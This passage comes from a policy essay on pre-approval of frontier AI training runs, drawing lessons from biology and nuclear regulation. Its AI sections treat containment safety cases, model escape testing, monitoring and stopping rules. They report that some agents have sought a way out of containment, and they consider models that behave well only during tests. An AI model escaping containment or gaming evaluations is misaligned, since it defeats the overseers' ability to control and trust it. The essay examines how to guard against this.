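According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must then write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

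#### One claim worked through

Suppose a firm is about to start a run in which agents practise writing software. Its safety case might include the claim that no agent will reach a computer outside the training cluster.

The firm offers two pieces of evidence. The cluster has no connection to the internet, which an inspector can check. The firm also had its strongest existing model try to escape 300 times, and it failed every time. By the formula used for drug trials, that model's chance of escaping on one attempt is probably below 1 per cent. But if the run gave agents a million chances to try, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 escapes. The new model may also be better at escaping than the old one. The firm's case therefore depends mostly on the cluster having no internet connection.

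The dissenter objects that a server holding saved copies of web pages could pass messages out. The firm removes the server and tests the cluster again.

The stopping condition covers what the firm cannot know beforehand. The run stops if anyone confirms an outside connection, or if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. (OpenAI adopted a 30-minute rule of this kind in August, and estimated that its monitoring added 20 per cent to the computation it monitored.) The latest version of the model repeats the escape test every week. If it escapes once, training stops until the regulator has approved a new design.

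An official could approve this plan without knowing how good the model will be at hacking. The official would need to believe that someone will notice in time if the model becomes too good at hacking for its containment to hold. That is more reasonable to ask of a regulator, but it gets harder to believe as models get better at hiding what they do. Pachocki himself expects the main methods of checking models' behaviour to work less well as models improve.

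*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes an agreement under which six people from Apollo Research, a testing organisation, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened inside the company and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Before a run begins, a regulator could examine only the planned rewards and the monitors, because the other questions can't be answered without a model. The work also takes about as long as the 116-day run, so a regulator would need many such teams or would have to keep them in place from one run to the next.

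thezvi welcomes OpenAI's proposal but doubts that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about safety cases that work through a list of known risks, and would treat an attempted escape as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. In the worked example, that would mean investigating every serious attempt, which seems sensible, since a failed attempt is the earliest warning the firm is likely to get.

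#### Who approves each stage

Companies have already begun to approve their own work in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and use by customers, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three company policies it compared set conditions for halting development.

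A licensing authority could ask for the same documents and add an outside veto. It could also tie the stages to what a model can do. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed limits. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

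### Refusing a safe project or approving a dangerous one

A regulator can refuse a project that would have been safe, or approve one that turns out to be dangerous. People are much more likely to notice a dangerous approval. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and it killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required evidence that new drugs were safe. *Certified Safe* recounts that the law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad. Patients who die waiting for a safe drug are harder to identify, so their deaths rarely have the same effect on the law.

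The two mistakes can still be compared with a simple sum. Suppose that a safe project brings $10 billion in benefits, a dangerous one causes $1 trillion in damage, and the chance that a given project is dangerous is p. Refusal is better when

p × $1,000 billion > (1 − p) × $10 billion

which is true when p is above about 1 per cent. Suppose also that 2 of every 100 proposed runs are dangerous and officials cannot tell which. The best single decision is to refuse all 100, including 98 safe ones. (A different guess about the damage could just as easily make it best to approve them all.)

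Now let the officials approve the first part of each run and test the model before the rest. Assume that the test flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones. Of the original 100 runs, about 88 safe ones and an average of 0.2 dangerous ones pass. The chance that a model with a clean test is dangerous is

0.2 ÷ 88.4 ≈ 0.2 per cent

so officials can let it continue. They still stop about 10 safe projects, and on average one dangerous model gets through in every 500 runs.

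This result depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. If models learned to behave well during tests, and the test caught only half of the dangerous ones, a model that passed would have a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, and officials would again refuse everything.

Approval in stages also depends on nothing going badly wrong before the test. In this example, if more than about 38 per cent of the dangerous runs did their damage during the stage officials had already approved, it would again be better to refuse all runs. Approval in stages therefore needs good containment and security from the first day, since a thief who copies a half-trained model can finish training it elsewhere.

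Stopping a run halfway is also harder than refusing it at the start. At $2 per chip-hour, the firm with 100,000 chips has spent about $280 million by day 58. It will have hired lawyers, promised the model to customers and won support in Congress. Officials would be in a stronger position if the licence had specified, before the firm spent any money, which test results would end the run.

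## What prior approval has done in biology

Biologists have had to clear some experiments with an outside body since the 1970s, often when nobody could say what the experiment would produce. In Britain this duty mostly comes from statute and applies to everyone, while in the United States it is mostly a condition of research grants and applies to those who accept them.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some of them worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but Western biologists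 seem to have complied, though the pause lasted only about seven months and required little sacrifice from most of them.

About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier work would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would continue to defer the most dangerous experiments.

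The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. Scientists with NIH grants had to submit each planned experiment to a committee at their own university and use the level of containment the guidelines required, or they could lose the grant. The guidelines did not bind companies, which had no grant to lose, although several voluntarily sent NIH their plans. Congress debated bills that would have covered everyone but passed none. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which contains Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on every laboratory within its limits.

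At least one team broke the rules early on. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for rat insulin, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. They said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The journal *Science* made the violation public that September.

NIH began to relax the guidelines at the end of the 1970s, after researchers tested some of the fears directly. In a maximum-containment laboratory, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice were much harder to infect this way than with the virus itself. Other work suggested that the standard laboratory strain could not easily settle in the human gut. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only a local committee's approval, or none, and in 1982 a company was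 selling human insulin made by bacteria.

Some of the original controls survive. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that scientists with NIH money still need the NIH director's approval before deliberately transferring drug resistance to bacteria, which Berg's letter had singled out in 1974. Laboratories must report significant accidents within 30 days, and some exposures immediately, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. In August 2026, NIH proposed replacement rules in its *Request for Comment* (2026). They would cover natural germs as well as modified ones, reduce the paperwork for low-risk work, and apply to privately funded research at any institution that takes NIH money.

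This is the most encouraging case for supporters of approval, since the rules began strict, loosened as evidence came in and did not stop an industry from growing. But the hazard turned out to be small, so we can't tell from it whether the committees would have caught a dangerous experiment. Researchers got the evidence for relaxing the rules by running a feared experiment inside the best containment available. An AI developer can try the same thing, but some of OpenAI's agents have looked for a way out of containment, which bacteria do not do.

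### A licence for each embryo project

In Britain the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. This requirement applies regardless of who funds the work. A research licence covers one project, names the premises and a person responsible for them, and lasts for up to three years.

The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, must be satisfied that the project serves a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding miscarriage or serious disease, and that the work needs human embryos. Outside scientists review the application, an ethics committee must approve the project, and inspectors visit the site. Parliament also barred researchers from keeping an embryo for more than 14 days, or past the first sign of the body's axis if that appears sooner, and the regulator cannot waive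 this limit. Unlicensed research can bring two years in prison, and breaking the 14-day limit can bring ten.

Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, wanted to learn how embryos develop in their first week by editing their genes. Her application became public in September 2015, the authority announced its approval the following February, and her team published its results in September 2017. The editing method was new, but the project fitted a familiar legal category because the embryos were for research and nobody could implant them in a woman.

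A less familiar project took much longer. In November 2006 two British teams applied to put human DNA into animal eggs, partly because human eggs are scarce. The authority was unsure whether the law covered such embryos and held a public consultation before granting the licences in January 2008. The authority took about five months to decide on a new method in an existing category and 14 months to decide on a new category. A regulator of frontier AI should expect many projects in new categories, and a developer could release several models in 14 months.

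Scientists have since learned to grow stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos without using an egg or sperm, which the Act does not clearly cover. The authority has treated these models as outside its licensing powers, and in 2024 British scientists drew up a voluntary code for them. Better algorithms can likewise weaken a compute threshold without anyone breaking the law.

### Notice for low risks, consent for high ones

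Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 require only notice for the less dangerous work and prior consent for the rest, combining two approaches that people in the AI debate usually treat as rivals. The regulations apply to both universities and companies. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, runs the system with the environment ministry.

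Before starting, a laboratory must assess the risk of its own work, take advice from a safety committee and place the work in one of four classes, according to the containment it needs.

| Class of work with modified microbes | What the laboratory must do | How long it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no risk or negligible risk | Notify the site once | Until officials acknowledge the notice, normally within 10 working days |
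| 2: low risk | Notify each activity | Until acknowledgement at a site already used for such work, otherwise 45 days |
| 3: moderate risk | Get consent for each activity | Up to 45 days at a site already approved for the class, otherwise up to 90 |
| 4: high risk | Get consent for each activity | The same as for class 3 |

Officials can pause the review period while they wait for missing information, so an incomplete application takes longer. Because most laboratories never need consent, officials can spend their time on the few that do. Laboratories that have already shown they can contain dangerous work are also rewarded with half the wait for their next project at the same site.

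The weak point is that the laboratory chooses the class for its own work. Officials can challenge the choice, but for class 1 work the laboratory normally has to tell them only about the premises, not about each experiment. If it puts a risky project in class 1, whether by mistake or for convenience, officials might not find out until an inspection or an accident.

Prior approval also does not ensure that a facility is kept in good repair. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey, where two organisations held government licences to work with the virus under separate rules on animal diseases. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through their shared drains, which were old and leaking. The work had been declared and approved, and the hazard was well understood. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it approved a containment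 plan and did not return to check it.

### Dangerous pathogens in the United States

American officials have found it much harder to settle rules for experiments that make germs more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. Scientists do this work to learn which changes would let a natural virus cause a pandemic. In 2012 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch respiratory diseases much as people do. Before publication, flu researchers had agreed to stop this work for 60 days, and they extended the pause to about a year.

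The government imposed a pause of its own in October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled dangerous germs. Staff at one laboratory had mistakenly sent live anthrax to another, and researchers had found forgotten vials of live smallpox in a cold room. The pause stopped federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious. It affected 21 projects, according to GAO.

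The US pause on funding for some gain-of-function research ended in 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for reviewing such work. Scientists applied for grants in the usual way. If the funding agency "reasonably anticipated" that a project would create, transfer or use an enhanced germ with pandemic potential, it sent the proposal to a group of experts from several fields. They considered, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could handle an accident. Their advice did not bind the agency.

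The department's own page on the framework, from HHS, records only four reviews.

| Referred | Project | Reviewers' view of the dangerous part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread by air | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money in 2019 |
| 2018 | How bird flu spreads among mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money in 2019 |
| 2019 | Network of influenza research centres | Not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded the rest of the work |
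| 2024 | Not public | Not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded none of it |

GAO gives a different account of the 2019 project. It says the reviewers found the work acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH funded it after the scientists switched to safer methods. In GAO's account, no reviewer had turned anything down by the autumn of 2022.

The two projects from 2018 won their grants in 2013 and lost permission for the dangerous part in October 2014. They waited more than four years for a decision, although the scientists could spend the money on other work in the meantime. Officials spent most of that time deciding what the rules should be, and the review itself took about a year or less.

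Four reviews in about seven years might mean that few scientists wanted to do such work, that the prospect of a review discouraged them, or that NIH did not refer everything it should have. GAO found some support for the last explanation, since nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated" and officials could interpret it differently from one proposal to the next. The framework also excluded natural viruses, surveillance, work on producing vaccines and privately funded research.

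A review that depends on what officials expect will miss the experiment that surprises them, as happened with a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit. The grant paid for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had decided that it fell outside the federal framework for reviewing risky pathogen research. In one experiment, mice infected with a combined virus became sicker than mice infected with the original one. NIH called the result unexpected in 2021 and said that EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. NIH has said that the viruses in those experiments were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have become it. The main difficulty in approving an AI training run is also that its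 results may surprise the reviewers.

#### A policy that lasted no time at all

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, covering research funded by any federal agency. The U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy* (2024) gave institutions a year to prepare, until 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that universities had already prepared by then.

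The order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research at once. NIH applied it in June 2025 with a broad definition, covering any research that enhanced a disease-causing agent's ability to cause disease or to spread (a University of Maine compliance page reproduces the definition). The 120-day deadline for a new policy passed in early September without one, as Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported. The White House finished the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

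### The American position in 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and requires a review of borderline ones. It lists seven outcomes of concern, such as making a germ spread more easily, weakening a vaccine's protection, or bringing back an extinct germ. No agency may fund an experiment that could seriously harm society and either aims at one of these outcomes or carries a "substantial risk" of it. If an experiment only "could potentially" have such an outcome, the scientist may apply for funding.

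The scientist makes the first judgement in a signed statement. For a borderline project, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays outside the ban. The funding agency passes these to a single national review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. If a project already under way seems to have moved into banned research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

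The penalties are still mostly financial. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists declare that their work raises no concern. A false statement therefore has at most a one in four chance of being audited that year, and the auditor would still have to spot the problem.

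GAO's old complaint about vague terms probably applies here too. Under the policy, a result is likely enough to count if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy does not define the "substantial risk" that turns a reviewable project into a banned one. The American Society for Microbiology has objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and will impede the country's response to disease. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of taking the risk of a ban.

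Delays have also continued. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every flagged project paused until the agency had published its guidance and the government had set up the review body. The guidance was due within 120 days, by 17 November, although another passage of the policy allows 180. A project flagged in June 2025 would have waited 17 months even if NIH met the earlier date.

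These rules don't cover private laboratories that receive no federal money. The government "strongly" encourages them to adopt similar checks, and concedes in a footnote that banning the work everywhere would take further legislation. Institutions that take federal money must report their privately funded work of this kind once a year. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concern. Otherwise, the policy covers using software to design a more dangerous virus only when the proposal includes plans to make it.

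Officials have spent 12 years on rules for this kind of research, but it is very hard to say whether the rules have made anyone safer. Specialists still dispute the harms and benefits of the research itself. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) surveyed the literature from 2019 to 2024 and found no outbreak that had definitely resulted from it. One of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought the evidence that such research caused COVID-19 was "beyond a reasonable doubt", while the other seven could name no definite case of an outbreak it had caused. The experts were evenly split on whether the research had helped to produce vaccines and treatments.

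### Three cases of undeclared work

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet government soon expanded its weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it. The decisive evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

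Biopreparat is a warning against relying too heavily on whistleblowers. It stayed secret from the outside world for well over a decade, even though it was a large project that many people could have reported. Its staff lived in a police state, knew only their own part of the work and had almost nobody safe to tell.

He Jiankui, a biologist in Shenzhen, edited human embryos to try to make the children resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born in 2018. Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting such embryos but carried no criminal penalty, and a court later found that his team had forged its ethics approval. In November 2018, while he was preparing to announce the births, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review* found an entry for the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime.

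Several foreign scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans. One learned of the pregnancy seven months before the news broke and objected privately, but did not disclose it. Telling a colleague he is wrong is much easier than reporting him, especially when he works in another country and it isn't obvious which authority would act.

In December 2022 a code-enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in California, noticed a garden hose running into a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found an unlicensed laboratory run by a company that sold pregnancy and COVID-19 test kits. The laboratory held about a thousand mice and thousands of containers of biological material. Federal inspectors later found labels for at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and malaria, but did not test the contents of the containers. Prosecutors charged the man who ran the laboratory with selling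 misbranded kits and lying to officials.

The laboratory had no federal grant, so the research rules described above did not apply to it. The Congressional Research Service had noted in *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* that private research may fall outside some American controls. GAO has for years asked the government to create a single federal body to assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones. The government had not created one by December 2025.

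A defector, a journalist and an alert city employee uncovered these projects, not a licensing authority. These are only the cases that came to light, so they probably overstate how often chance exposes hidden work. They still suggest that an AI regulator should make it easy for outsiders to report something odd, and should not rely on its application process to reveal people who never apply.

### How far AI resembles biology

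Attaching rules to research grants, as the United States did in biology, would do little to restrain AI companies. Most biologists depend on public grants, so NIH could impose detailed rules without an Act of Congress. Frontier AI developers raise their money from investors and customers, so a similar rule for AI would bind a university group with a federal grant but leave OpenAI almost unaffected.

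Government contracts might extend prior approval to some AI developers. Under the July 2026 policy, each grant must state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue an institution that lies about complying. A federal agency that buys AI services could put similar terms in its contracts and apply them to all of a developer's training, much as NIH proposes to cover private research at institutions it funds. But a developer could refuse the contract, and the one most determined to avoid oversight probably would. Companies can't avoid the British statutes this way, so those statutes are a better guide for regulating private companies.

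Asilomar worked partly because the field was small and its members needed each other's approval. Biologists build careers by publishing, so a journal or grant committee can deny much of the reward to anyone who breaks the rules. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from methods they keep secret. The leading companies still have few enough technical staff for the key people to meet. But the scientists who paused in 1974 gave up a few months of papers, while a developer that pauses alone may lose customers worth billions. He Jiankui's case shows that scientists who disapprove may also keep quiet.

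Embryo research and large AI training runs both need physical materials that officials can watch. Embryo research needs donated eggs and a clinic, and large training runs need thousands of chips. But a model's weights, unlike an embryo, can be copied and sent to a thousand people once someone steals them. And when American officials had to decide what to do about biological research that needs only a computer, they largely left it alone. Algorithmic research in AI mostly needs only a computer too, so biology offers no example of a government successfully licensing that kind of work.

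The British classes for modified organisms are perhaps the most useful model for an AI regulator, which could use similar classes to require notice for most training runs and consent for a few. A biologist can look up whether a germ infects people, how it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. AI has no accepted equivalent, and companies write their own scales of dangerous abilities. NIH's 1976 categories were also partly guesswork, but a cautious guess did little damage because the agency could revise it within a few years.

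An AI regulator could use the same method even without the lists. Laboratories normally start from the hazards of the original organism and then ask what the planned change might add. A developer could start from how its last model behaved in testing. A company whose agents had broken out of a test would need consent for the next run, while one with a harmless model would only have to send a notice.

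This would fail when a small change has a large effect, as has happened in biology. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had added one gene to mousepox, a virus that doesn't infect people. The altered virus killed even some mice that had been vaccinated against it.

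## What declaration and inspection have done in nuclear science

Nuclear science has long had both kinds of rule that people now propose for AI, licensing and declaration. Within a country, anyone who wants to hold nuclear material or run a reactor usually needs a licence first. Between countries, the main rule is that a government must declare what nuclear material it has and where to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body whose inspectors check the declaration. A government doesn't need the agency's consent to build another reactor.

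### Licensing reactors

The United States has licensed private reactors since the 1950s. Under the older procedure, a company applies for a construction permit based on a preliminary design, then for an operating licence once construction is well advanced. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for both at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides on these applications and also licenses nuclear material and the people who operate the reactors.

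Universities need licences for their research reactors, although Congress told the regulator to keep the burden on them to a minimum. Most of these reactors produce no more than a few megawatts of heat, while a large power station produces about 3,000. A research reactor above 10 megawatts generally counts as a testing facility and gets a fuller review. The 10-megawatt limit works like a compute threshold, but power is a better guide to a reactor's danger than FLOP is to a model's, because the amount of radioactive material in the core rises with power.

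Licensed American power reactors have a good safety record. In the worst accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of one reactor's core melted, but little radiation escaped and nobody has shown that it killed anyone. The deadliest American reactor accident killed three servicemen in Idaho in 1961, at an experimental Army reactor that needed no licence. Britain's worst, a fire at Windscale in 1957, also happened at a government reactor without a licence, and Parliament introduced licensing two years later. (Both were early designs, so the lack of a licence may not explain the difference.)

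Licensing did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, though. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and engineers who wanted to warn other operators failed to do so in time. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had neglected overall safety. An AI regulator that spent all its time on applications for new training runs could similarly neglect the models already in use.

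### Whether licensing stopped construction

Critics say that licensing prevented accidents partly by keeping reactors from being built. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) repeats a claim from the American Action Forum, a think tank, that only two nuclear plants had won approval under the previous framework since 1989. The claim seems to confuse approval with construction. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors at eight sites. Companies finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion. They never started building the other ten, mostly because natural gas had become cheap and demand for electricity had stopped growing.

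Vogtle's owners applied in March 2008 and received their licence just under four years later. Construction of the first reactor then took more than eleven years, and the cost of the two reactors rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The reactors were a new type whose detailed design was unfinished when work began, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017.

The critics have a better case about earlier decades. For 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977, the average cost before interest was about three times the original estimate. Regulators changed the safety rules while many of these plants were half built, especially after Three Mile Island, and builders had to redo finished work. Each year of delay also added interest, which came to $300 million for a company that had borrowed $3 billion at 10 per cent.

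American utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, several years before the Three Mile Island accident, because demand for electricity was growing much more slowly than they had expected. Many also built one-off designs and so learned little from one plant to the next. South Korea also licenses reactors, but it kept building them, often to the same design. Licensing probably made American reactors much more expensive and much slower to build, but many of the cancelled plants would have failed even without it. The plants that regulation did prevent were a loss, because utilities often burned coal instead, and coal smoke has killed far more Americans than reactors have.

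The government is now trying to speed up the process. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that contested hearings, which often took years, will have to finish within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the complexity of the application. The 12-month group includes reactors of a type already built and operated, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). An AI regulator could save less time this way, because developers seldom build the same frontier model twice. The NRC must also meet its new deadlines while losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that an NRC commissioner told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most experienced.

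### How international safeguards work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states. Every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons and agrees to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

The state starts by declaring its material and describing the design of each plant that handles it. Plant operators then keep accounts. At intervals they measure everything on site and calculate

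material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For sealed fuel rods, which staff can simply count, the answer should be zero. For liquids and powders it rarely is, because no measurement is exact. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent. The uncertainty is

0.01 × 8,000 = 80 kilograms

and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The accounts alone could therefore miss the loss of ten bombs' worth.

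Inspectors make up for this with seals on containers, cameras and their own measurements. They also wipe surfaces with cotton swabs and send the dust to a laboratory. Last year they spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days at each, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

When something doesn't match, the agency asks the state to explain, and it can take more samples or request a special inspection of a place outside its routine visits. If it still can't establish that the material is in peaceful use, its 35-state Board of Governors can refer the case to the UN Security Council, the only body that can impose sanctions that bind every country.

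### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s while secretly trying to build a bomb. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. Thorne (1992) recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did much of its secret work in other buildings there.

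The IAEA had more authority than it used. When governments negotiated the standard inspection agreement, they rejected a proposal to limit checks to the material a state had reported. But inspectors checked one declared plant at a time and did not look for undeclared ones. Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office when he wrote *Timeline Iraq* (2004), attributes this to a general belief that states which had signed the treaty would keep their promises.

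Iraq's secret uranium enrichment program came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The Security Council ordered it to declare everything and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq's first declaration, in April 1991, denied that it had any material usable in weapons. At Tarmiya, inspectors noticed that a factory supposed to make transformers had a huge electricity supply. Some weeks later, acting on intelligence reports, a team arrived unannounced at a military camp. Guards stopped the team at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two colleagues drove after it and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with parts for calutrons, machines that use giant magnets to enrich uranium.

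Iraq had used electromagnetic separation to enrich uranium, a method that the United States had given up in the 1940s and that some people called obsolete. Iraq later admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. Thorne advised against discounting any possibility, and that advice also applies to AI regulators who look only for large training runs of the usual kind.

Inspectors did much better when they had the right to go anywhere. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and the American-led search after the invasion did not contradict that finding. The inspectors' accurate report did not prevent the invasion, which began less than two weeks later.

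### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 IAEA members approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to close the gap that Iraq had used. A state that adopts it must declare where it makes sensitive equipment, and even nuclear research that uses no nuclear material (the IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists the additions). The first declaration is due within 180 days and updates are due every May, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration's *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021). Inspectors can visit undeclared places on 24 hours' notice and some buildings at declared sites on two hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

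The duty to declare research under the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol is the closest nuclear precedent for declaring algorithmic research in AI, but it is narrow. It excludes theoretical and basic scientific research. A government only has to make every reasonable effort to report private enrichment research that it neither funds nor controls.

Baute believes that Iraq could not have hidden most of its work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had these powers. That is plausible for a site they already visited, but less so for a remote one they didn't know about. Iraq could also have declined to sign the protocol, which is voluntary. In mid-2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The agency's conclusions for 2024 show how much harder it is to check for undeclared material than for declared material. It concluded that all nuclear material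 was in peaceful use in 75 states, but for 61 others that had also adopted the protocol, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea's protocol took effect in February 2004. When the government submitted its first declaration that August, it told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium in 2000 without reporting it.

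Scientists at a South Korean institute had been using lasers to separate isotopes of metals such as gadolinium, and tried the same equipment on uranium. They produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). About 14 scientists took part, and South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorised the work. The president said, "We have no ambition beyond science," according to POGO's *Tensions Build as South Korea's Nuclear Research is Made Public* (2004).

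The sample held about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, the form that bomb-makers need. The IAEA assumes a bomb takes 25 kilograms, more than a million times as much. The agency was more worried that the scientists had practised enrichment at all, and that they had used uranium metal from a batch of about 154 kilograms that South Korea had made in the 1980s and never reported.

Inspectors had asked to visit the laser laboratory in December 2002 and April 2003. South Korea refused both times, as it was entitled to do because the visits were voluntary. Once the protocol was in force, it let them in but would not allow samples until it had filed its declaration, and it still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. The institute told the ministry about the experiments only in late June 2004, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. If so,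 the ministry did not know about the experiments when it gave inspectors its earlier assurances.

Swabs exposed an older experiment, from 1982, in which scientists in Seoul dissolved irradiated uranium and tried to extract the plutonium. In 1997 inspectors found two particles there that matched nothing South Korea had declared. They were cautious about the result because swab sampling was fairly new. Two years later they raised it with South Korea, which did not admit the experiment. Further samples confirmed the finding, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004, 22 years after it happened.

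The Board called the failure to report a matter "of serious concern", but it also noted the small quantities and South Korea's co-operation, and it did not refer the case to the Security Council (IAEA, 2004). Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) complained that the agency was pursuing Iran indefinitely for similar breaches, although Iran had not enriched uranium to as high a level. Iran's programme was much bigger, but the complaint has some force because the rules did not define how serious a breach had to be before the Board referred it.

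Fourteen people had kept the enrichment secret for four years. The protocol helped here mainly by setting a deadline, because officials who had to sign a full declaration had a strong reason to find out what their scientists had been doing.

### Iran shuts inspectors out

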